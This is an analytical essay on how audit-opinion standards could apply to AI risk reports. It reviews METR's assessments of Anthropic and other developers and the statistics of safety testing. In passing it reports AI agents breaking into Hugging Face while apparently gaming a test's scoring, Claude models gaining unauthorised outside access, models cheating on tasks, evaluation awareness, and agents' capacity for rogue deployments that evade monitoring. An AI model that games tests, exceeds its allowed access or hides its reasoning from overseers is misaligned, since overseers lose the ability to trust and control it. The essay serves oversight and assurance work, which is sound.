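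The developer's own risk thresholds could give this test some structure. An error would be material if it hid that a model had crossed one. Readers can look the thresholds up, and the IAASB counts a deviation from an identified threshold as relevant to materiality. But the developer chose them, and the dispute over Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has reached one. Capability thresholds also don't specify how much traffic may go unscreened. An auditor may need to investigate further when a result is just below the limit, as in an IAASB example where the criteria allow a 10% error rate and a test finds 9%.

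An error could also be considered material if correcting it would change the developer's risk rating, for example from "low" to "moderate". This test suits an insurer that sets its price by the rating. However, if the categories are broad, the risk could rise tenfold and still be rated "low", and the insurer would want to know about such an increase. The auditor would also have to redo part of the risk assessment to determine the correct rating.

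The auditor could instead ask whether the error would have led a reasonable insurer to change its price or a regulator to demand restrictions. This makes more sense than asking whether the error would have changed the decision to deploy the model. The deployment test looks closest to the IAASB's test because it concerns a real decision, but the developer makes that decision, and the report is mainly for other people. If a developer were determined to release its model whatever the auditor found, almost nothing would be material under the deployment test.

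All three are probably best used as warning signs, with the readers' decisions as the final test. Any one of them would be enough to make an error material, and so would deliberate concealment or known serious misuse through a gap, however small. The auditor should write this rule down before seeing the logs, because an auditor who sets the limit afterwards will face pressure to set it just above whatever went wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test metrics and success criteria in advance for a similar reason. The IAASB allows a longer report to disclose its materiality levels, and readers of an AI safety report could hardly interpret "in all material respects" without them.

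The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets rules for audits under the Digital Services Act, defines the materiality threshold as the point at which errors would reasonably affect the auditor's findings, conclusions and opinions. It doesn't give a number either, so the auditor has to decide where that point lies.

### The safeguards claim under five sets of facts

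In each row below, the auditor reaches a different finding about the same statement. The first opinion gives the statement as a full sentence, which is shortened to "the statement" in the shorter opinions.

| What the auditor finds | Opinion | Draft wording |
|---|---|---|
| The API filters failed for 11 minutes, leaving about 230,000 requests unscreened. The developer later screened its saved copies and found no serious misuse. | Unmodified | "In our opinion, the developer's statement that its misuse safeguards screened all traffic to Model M from 1 January to 30 June 2026 is, in all material respects, fairly stated." |
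| A small gap: a faulty update switched off the coding agent's filters for nine days, affecting about 45 million requests, or 0.5% of the total. | Qualified | "In our opinion, except for the effects of the nine-day failure on the coding agent, the statement is, in all material respects, fairly stated." |
| A large gap: the API filters were off from 1 February to 30 June, affecting about half of all requests. | Adverse | "In our opinion, because the safeguards did not run on the API for five of the six months, the statement is not fairly stated." |
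| The coding agent has no logs. The records for the other products are complete. | Qualified | "In our opinion, except for the possible effects of failures that the missing coding-agent logs might have shown, the statement is, in all material respects, fairly stated." |
| No product has logs, and no other records can replace them. | Disclaimer | "We do not express an opinion on the statement, because without logs for any product we could not obtain enough evidence to form one." |

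The opinion in the first row is clean, even though 230,000 unscreened requests make "all traffic" literally false, mostly because a later check showed that nobody had exploited the outage. If the developer had deleted those requests, the auditor would find it much harder to treat the 11-minute outage as immaterial. The auditor would still record the outage, because the IAASB requires auditors to add up uncorrected findings unless they are clearly trivial, a much lower threshold than materiality. Twenty such outages could be material together. The simplest remedy is for the developer to correct its statement before the auditor signs.

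The nine-day gap is material because an insurer would want to know that one product had no filters for more than a week. It doesn't seem pervasive, since it affected one product and 0.5% of the traffic. But if the developer had instead stated that "the risk of catastrophic misuse of Model M was low", the same gap might well be pervasive, because one user could do all the damage through that product. The "substantial proportion" test suits account balances and perhaps filter coverage, but it is a poor guide to a system that is only as secure as its least protected product.

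Disclosure can also change the opinion. If the developer rewrites its statement to admit the nine-day failure and describe it properly, the auditor could still qualify a conclusion about the safeguards themselves under the IAASB's rules. But if the terms of the engagement require a conclusion on the developer's statement, the auditor can give a clean one and add an emphasis of matter, a paragraph that points readers to the admitted failure. An insurer who reads only the opinion sentence could see a qualified opinion or a clean one for the same nine days, depending on the terms the developer and auditor agreed.

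When logs are missing, the auditor first looks for other evidence, such as billing records that show how many requests customers sent and separate counters that show how many the filters processed. If those agree closely enough, there is no scope limitation, and the missing logs don't lead to a modified opinion. If nothing can replace the coding agent's logs, the gap could affect 10% of traffic, and a qualified opinion seems right for a claim about coverage. If the same is true of every product's logs, the filters could have been off for most of the period, so the auditor has to disclaim an opinion.

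A developer might be tempted to withhold evidence of failures to get a disclaimer instead of an adverse opinion. The standards make this harder but don't prevent it. If the developer restricts the auditor's work in advance and the auditor believes this will lead to a disclaimer, the IAASB bars the auditor from accepting the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. In a financial audit, if managers impose a restriction later, the auditor must ask them to lift it. If they refuse, the auditor must look for other evidence and normally tell the board. If the possible effect of the missing evidence is still pervasive, ISA 705 requires the auditor to withdraw where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise to disclaim. An auditor who has already found a material error must describe it in the report even when missing evidence leads to a disclaimer. So if the developer deleted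 most of its logs but the auditor found proof of a five-week failure in the rest, the report would still have to describe that failure.

ISA 705 also provides for a disclaimer in extremely rare cases where an auditor has enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but cannot form an opinion because the uncertainties could interact. Such cases seem less unusual for AI than for company accounts. An auditor might have good evidence about what a model can do, how often its filters fail and how well the company protects its weights, and still not know how likely a catastrophe is when all three go wrong together. ISAE 3000's rules on modified conclusions have no matching provision, so an auditor of a risk report would have to treat the interaction as missing evidence.

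### One overall opinion or several

The statement about Model M concerns a single set of safeguards. A developer's risk report might cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, theft of weights and loss of human control. The auditor would then have to decide whether to give one opinion on the whole report or one on each area.

The best argument for separate opinions is that the evidence and criteria are much stronger in some areas than in others. An auditor may have clear records on who can copy the weights but no accepted way to judge whether a model might evade human control. A single opinion would probably be qualified or disclaimed year after year because of the weakest area, and readers would learn little about the rest. Accountants already issue mixed reports. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a sample report that gives reasonable assurance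 on some parts of a company's sustainability report and limited assurance on others.

Separate opinions would also tell readers more in this example. If the coding agent's logs are missing, the auditor could give clean opinions on the API and the chat app and a disclaimer on the coding agent. A customer who uses only the API would then have a clear opinion on the product they use. Materiality would also change, because the auditor judges it against the part that the opinion covers. The nine-day failure affected 0.5% of all traffic but about 5% of the coding agent's traffic.

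Audits under the Digital Services Act already use this approach. The European Commission requires the auditor to reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal obligation. The auditor then gives an opinion on the platform's compliance with the relevant chapter of the law, and on each voluntary code it has joined. The comments can criticise the benchmark the platform used, but cannot concern whether it complied. Such comments would be useful in audits of AI safety frameworks, because an auditor could report that the developer's filters ran as its policy required, while commenting that the policy sets the blocking threshold too high.

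When a platform fails to comply for only part of the year, the Commission requires a negative conclusion, but the report must also reflect that the platform complied for the rest of the period. The nine-day gap would therefore lead to a dated "negative" conclusion, which is harsher in tone than a qualified opinion and arguably clearer. In practice, three labels may not have been enough. The published audit report on YouTube from Google (2024) includes management's own article-by-article list, which has a label for "Partial compliance (negative – except for)". The label borrows accountants' wording for qualified opinions, although the scheme had no such category.

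An important advantage of a single opinion is that the auditor has to consider how the areas affect each other. A clean opinion on misuse safeguards, for example, means much less if the weights are easy to steal. Separate opinions can miss these interactions. They also let the developer advertise selectively, for instance by publicizing four clean opinions out of five without mentioning that the fifth, on loss of control, was not clean.

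ISA 705 bars an auditor who gives an adverse opinion or disclaimer on the financial statements as a whole from giving a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, under the same accounting framework, because the two would contradict each other. By the same logic, an AI auditor who concluded that a risk report as a whole was not fairly presented could not also certify its chapter on cyberattacks. Giving a separate opinion on each risk area, with no overall opinion, would avoid the contradiction and for now looks like the better choice. The report's first page should then list every risk area, including those on which the auditor gives no opinion, and explain any weakness in one area that undermines another.

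### Pass or fail, grades and probabilities

The four opinions are close to a pass/fail system with some room for exceptions. The main arguments for keeping them are that a contract or law can attach consequences to an adverse opinion, and that the auditor can't use vague wording to avoid a clear conclusion. But a clean opinion looks the same whether the developer barely met the criteria or far exceeded them. The developer also has a strong incentive to dispute any finding that could change the opinion.

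Grades would reveal more than a pass or fail and would give a developer that already passes a reason to improve. DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, a template for reports on AI systems, uses a four-point scale to rate the whole system and each stage of its development, from defining the problem to monitoring the finished product. A 1 means the auditor did not have enough access, a 2 means the system falls short of baseline industry expectations, a 3 means it meets baseline expert expectations but lacks evidence of best practice, and a 4 means it meets best practice.

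This scale combines some findings that the grid keeps separate. A rating of 1 works like a disclaimer, but its place at the bottom makes an unexamined system look worse than one that the auditor examined and found deficient. Readers can't tell from a rating of 3 whether the developer failed to follow best practice or merely couldn't prove that it had. For the safeguards claim, the nine-day failure and the missing coding-agent logs could easily earn the same grade. A better scale would grade performance only where the auditor had enough evidence, and report any lack of evidence separately.

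Probabilities appeal most to people who have to make decisions about rare disasters. An insurer can do more with "a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe this year" than with "low". Over many years, readers could also compare an auditor's forecasts with what happened. For some claims, an auditor could calculate such a figure properly. If a fraction *p* of requests went unscreened, the chance that a random sample of *n* requests would contain none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 3,000, this is about 5%. An auditor who found no failures in such a sample could therefore state with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of requests had gone unscreened, though that could still be nearly 9 million requests.

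No comparable sample exists for catastrophes. An estimate that the probability of one is 1 in 10,000 would rest largely on the auditor's judgement, and another competent auditor might say 1 in 100. Suitable criteria should produce more consistency between auditors than this, and the number would look more exact than the reasoning behind it. An auditor could publish such an estimate as a separate finding, with a range and its assumptions, but it shouldn't replace the opinion.

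If a claim is measurable, the developer should usually put the number in its own statement, and the auditor should leave the opinion in its ordinary form. The developer could claim that its filters screened at least 99% of each product's requests in every week of the period. The 11-minute outage would not breach that standard, but the nine-day failure would. The auditor could then say plainly whether the claim was true, and the insurer could decide whether 99% was good enough.

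## What have independent reviewers concluded about frontier developers so far?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, an assessment of four developers' internal AI agents, and a short investigation of a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. It issued none of these under an assurance standard, so none contains a formal opinion. METR appears to have agreed with Anthropic every time that the risk was low or very low, but it was often much less satisfied with the reasons Anthropic gave.

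METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) uses a grading system that the next two reviews largely kept. For each major claim, METR judges whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself agrees. It also rates its objections as minor, significant, or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, a significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty about some claim but does not overturn the key conclusion, and a critical issue probably affects that conclusion. None of the first three reviews lists a critical issue.

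### The pilot sabotage report (October 2025)

Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. They considered nine routes to such an outcome, including sabotaged safety research and manipulated decisions in major governments.

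METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous capability, and that METR's access to the model was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen. The checklist served much the same purpose as the signed letter that an auditor gets from managers. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak corroboration.

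The checklist led to one important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to make its reasoning look innocent, which gives reviewers worse evidence about its aims. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic also fixed many of the other issues METR raised before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new.

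METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of serious sabotage by Opus 4 was very low, in large part because the model wasn't very capable. That reason gets weaker as new models become more capable. METR's main disagreement was that Anthropic was too confident in its monitoring, because Opus 4 could have bad aims that never appeared in its written reasoning. METR also thought Anthropic understated the problem of "evaluation awareness", in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently. The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

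Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions. METR considered how much text Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its commercial interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text was material to METR's disagreements. METR judged the redactions justified on balance. Readers therefore knew that an outsider had read the text they couldn't see. Anthropic reviewed METR's document before publication and made no changes.

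### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026)

Anthropic made almost the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk of catastrophic outcomes substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR used a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the report. METR again agreed with the conclusion but had two major disagreements about the evidence.

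The first was about Anthropic's tests for misaligned goals. METR thought evaluation awareness could have weakened the results, and it knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, against 5 for the previous model, although it hadn't measured the two models in the same way. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR marked its agreement as "uncertain".

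The second disagreement was about how capable the model was. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't work as autonomously as an entry-level researcher. METR doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch dangerous new capabilities. It added that it was more confident in its own conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

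METR dropped or downgraded some objections after private correspondence with Anthropic. For example, Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had reviewed those environments by hand, so METR downgraded a related objection from significant to minor. In another exchange, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in one of its experiments and said that the model was probably less capable at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Auditors similarly treat a mistake in a sample as a sign that there may be others outside it.

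Anthropic revised its report on 3 March in response. METR published a review of each version, and the second, METR (2026), dropped two significant and six minor issues. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of either review but didn't use it. METR did reword one minor issue that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model.

### A conclusion without enough support (May 2026)

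The third review concerned the risk that an AI system able to do research by itself might rapidly speed up work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development (R&D) in any field was very low. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet fully automate it. The model already scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy for them to rule out that ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on the same survey of 16 employees.

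For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied an internal review, some results of its monitoring for faster AI progress, the questions from an employee survey, and details of how it had followed up with participants. METR could see from the questions how little the survey could establish. Employees had to say whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a less than 50% chance. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, each could have meant 49%, so the survey could not show that the probability was "very low".

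Five of the 16 participants had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that people might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer in conversation, though it had no sign of strong pressure in this case. In March, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers, but it later learned from Anthropic that one had never directly answered the question. METR had repeated Anthropic's mistake because it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

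METR also found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, which a better survey wouldn't have filled. Anthropic hadn't explained why AI would automate AI research before it automated other work, such as dangerous work in biology. The danger could also arise without full automation. If AI systems ran all the experiments and humans only chose the overall direction, progress could still accelerate massively.

METR found that the original report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because there were no credible reports, after months of public use, of the model substantially automating any dangerous field.

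Rejecting an argument means only that the reasons given don't establish the conclusion. To reject the conclusion itself, a reviewer needs evidence that it is false. For example, an auditor could reject a company's argument that it is solvent because 16 of its employees think so, then examine the bank records and find that it is solvent. METR similarly rejected an argument about Opus 4.6 but accepted its conclusion on other evidence.

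A regulator deciding whether to restrict Opus 4.6 would care most about the conclusion. An insurer deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next risk report should care more about the failed argument, because the outside evidence that supported the conclusion this time may not be available again. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of uneventful public use to draw on, and never will if it only uses the model internally. METR said its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

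METR published two versions of this review as well. The original covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April, and METR recommends it to readers as the review of what Anthropic first submitted. The updated version takes into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, and drops two issues: the miscounted survey response, which METR had rated significant, and the missing word "modest" in Anthropic's description of the tool improvements. It still describes the misreported survey, but only in a footnote and an appendix, and its summary contains no criticism of how Anthropic presented the evidence.

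METR's readers learn more than they would from an ordinary audit, in which the company corrects its errors before the auditor signs and the public sees only a clean opinion on the corrected accounts. However, the updated review judges a text that Anthropic had not yet finalised, and an auditor couldn't sign an opinion on expected corrections. METR said it would publish a further review if the final changes affected its views.

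### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next risk report was 186 pages long and covered February to July 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", rated the risk from automated R&D as low but with noticeably less confidence than before, and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

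Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more elaborate argument about misalignment than before. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, an objection METR had raised in both sabotage reviews. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which can't count as independent.

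METR's review of this section appeared on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check the report's reasoning but not its facts. Anthropic again had a right of veto and made no redactions. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made small changes to its text but none to its conclusions. thezvi's heading about METR questioning the method while affirming that risk is low seems to refer to this review.

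The review of the automated R&D section, published on 5 November, drew on far more evidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. METR examined this section as part of its 11-week investigation inside the company. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reposting of METR's account, the internal data covered training and computing use, benchmark results for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones.

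METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is only useful before the danger is high. METR and Anthropic disagree about whether Anthropic should already have been treating its models with more caution.

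The threshold is hard to apply partly because people measure acceleration against different baselines. As thezvi summarises it, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic's August statement compared research with AI to the same research without it. Both statements could be true if more computing power or more staff explains part of METR's doubling. In May, METR had also raised the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could fully automate it.

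For this work, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered. In the account that uncutnews.ch reposted, METR says it published its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It also conceded that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

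In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's next system card, a few days later, still did not count the R&D threshold as reached. He objects strongly to that decision. He notes that METR's estimate referred to a different internal model, but considers the two models reasonably close in capabilities.

### The Frontier Risk Report (May 2026)

The reviews of Anthropic all start from something the company wrote. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a direct assessment, in which METR chose the question and did the measuring itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR asked whether the AI agents working inside these companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026 could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

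Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, organising the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR found that the agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the report, says that METR explicitly excluded indirect ways AI might undermine human control, so the finding doesn't cover loss of control as a whole.

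The redaction statement says that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. METR admits that importance was a subjective judgement, and that the companies removed some interesting supporting detail without a note in the text. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which an insurer choosing which developers to cover would have wanted.

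The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on the reviews of Anthropic earlier that year. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, perhaps because it disliked what METR was finding. If the companies with the worst results were the most likely to withdraw, the published findings would be too favourable. METR disclosed all of this and stands by its conclusions.

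### The Hugging Face investigation (August 2026)

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, METR published an outside investigation, which found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. METR's investigators spent only a few days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. They were reconstructing an event, so they had no developer's claim of low risk to assess.

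A short investigation of this kind can establish that certain things happened, but it is much harder to show that nothing else did, especially when AI agents do most of the searching. Anthropic ran into this problem when it investigated incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first agentic search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. Only while preparing material to share with METR did staff discover that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

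An auditor who relied on AI agents would have to test their work much as auditors test a human specialist's, for example by rereading a sample of the records the agents had dismissed. The auditor would also need to know that the agents had received all the records, which they had not in Anthropic's first search.

The findings can still be useful to people other than the developer. METR's *Updates* lists written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate on 30 September about the incident. Senators are a very different audience from the engineers who need to fix a test environment, and a formal report would have had to specify which audience it was for.

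### Which formal opinions do these resemble?

The table matches each of METR's conclusions to the closest of the four audit opinions. The claim being judged is "the risk is low" or "very low" in the middle column, and "our report supports what it says" in the last column.

| METR's work | Opinion on the level of risk | Opinion on the developer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unmodified | Unmodified, with comments |
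| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unmodified | Qualified: "except for" weak evidence on hidden goals and capabilities |
| February R&D section, May 2026 | Unmodified | Adverse |
| August misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Unmodified, if thezvi's heading describes it correctly, but after very little work | Probably qualified |
| August R&D section, 5 November 2026 | Unmodified | Qualified, because METR could not accept that the models were clearly below the threshold |
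| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No close match, because METR tested no developer's claim | None |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | No close match | None, closer to a report of factual findings |

The Frontier Risk Report shows how much an opinion depends on the developer's claim. METR's finding would have pointed towards an adverse opinion if a developer had claimed that its agents could not start even a small rogue deployment. The same finding would have supported a clean opinion if the developer had claimed only that its agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust.

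An auditor probably couldn't have given any of the unmodified opinions in the middle column, because "low" and "very low" still lack suitable criteria. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. When METR agrees that risk is low, it is giving an informed judgement, and another competent reviewer might use "low" differently.

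METR's severity scale also differs from materiality, which depends on whether an error could change the decisions of the report's readers. METR instead rates an issue by whether it changes METR's own agreement with the key conclusion. This made a large difference in May. METR said that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic couldn't provide enough. The report received no critical issues, even though it failed to support its main claim, because METR knew from other sources that the claim was right. Someone who reads only the severity ratings would badly underestimate how weak the report was.

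METR also used the word "agree" both in October, after reading a single document, and in November, after 11 weeks inside the company. METR describes the difference in its text, but an accountant would also have had to state a level of assurance, and might well have refused to give even limited assurance on the October evidence.

Anthropic could have blocked publication of the March, May and 20 October reviews. The run of favourable conclusions is therefore a little less reassuring, because a harsher review might never have appeared. Anthropic partially guarded against this for the March and May reviews by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never come out. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports terms that now let METR publish its assessments without prior approval,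 subject to limited redactions.

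## How much confidence can the available evidence support?

METR relied on its own tests and months of uneventful public use when it accepted in May 2026 that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. A reviewer can reasonably form a view on evidence like that, but no auditor could currently give reasonable assurance that a frontier system is safe. Limited assurance wouldn't help much, because the auditor would still need some idea of how much the tests miss. An auditor could probably give reasonable assurance today on narrower claims about the developer's procedures and controls.

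### What a clean set of tests can show

Suppose a tester sends a model *n* dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

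For 3,000 clean runs the bound is about one in 1,000, and the same result is very weak evidence against rarer failures.

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 runs all come out clean | Clean runs it takes to bring the 95% bound down to this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | Almost 100% | 3 billion |

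If Model M, the hypothetical model that receives 9 billion requests in six months, failed on one request in 100,000, it would fail 90,000 times in that period, but a tester who ran it 3,000 times would almost certainly see no failures.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) derives the figure of three billion runs for computer programs and describes a way to reduce it. If someone can prove that a program works on all but 1% of its inputs, only that 1% needs testing, and 30 million runs are enough. Nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large language model answers requests. But the code that routes each request through a filter is ordinary software, so it might be possible to prove that no request can bypass the filter.

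Tests are much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model that fails once in 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests. Seven of the eight public test sets in the paper are at least that large. The largest has 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but anyone can check this arithmetic.

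### Why test runs differ from real use

The 3/*n* bound assumes independent runs, but testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 300. Kaur acknowledges that this correction is only approximate.

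Readers of published test results usually can't make this correction. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures about frontier models and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials depended on one another. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, stated that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a refusal. The testers had sampled 1,640 responses, five to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

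An unrepresentative sample is a worse problem than a correlated one. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. If the model fails on a kind of request the testers never tried, a clean result places no limit on how often it fails in use. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. However, the real requests were ordinary ones, and a set of attacks ought to look different from them. Comparing the tests with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knew of no large public collection. A developer's logs may well contain one, and an auditor should ask for it.

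Testing an agent is harder still, because its behaviour also depends on its tools and on the other agents it works with. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

In both sabotage reviews, METR raised the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Financial auditors don't have this problem when they sample invoices. Developers acknowledge it in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized", so anyone who looks only at the model's written reasoning will underestimate it. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that even verbalised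 awareness is significantly higher than in earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining a model's internal activity indicated that another model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down.

An auditor shouldn't simply discard transcripts in which a model suspects it is being tested, because the suspicion doesn't necessarily make it behave better. But nobody knows how much weaker those transcripts are as evidence, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model could recognise those too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for signs that four frontier models would sabotage safety research and reported no confirmed cases. It also compared two models' ability to tell tests from real use, and found that both could do so when asked. UK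 AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests of this kind "still nascent".

### How often would the tests catch a serious flaw?

In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 models (5%) have a serious hidden flaw. The tests catch 60% of the flawed models and raise a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. This means 200 flawed and 9,025 sound models pass, so a model that passes has about a 2.2% chance of being flawed (200 out of 9,225). If the tests caught 95% of the flawed models, only 25 would pass, and the chance would fall to about 0.3%.

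An insurer would see the same clean result in both cases, but the remaining risk would differ by a factor of about eight. The table also includes a weaker set of tests and a reader who starts out more suspicious. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

| Share of serious flaws the tests catch | Chance of a flaw after a clean result, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no better than the false-alarm rate) | 5% | 20% |
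| 35% | 3.5% | 14.6% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

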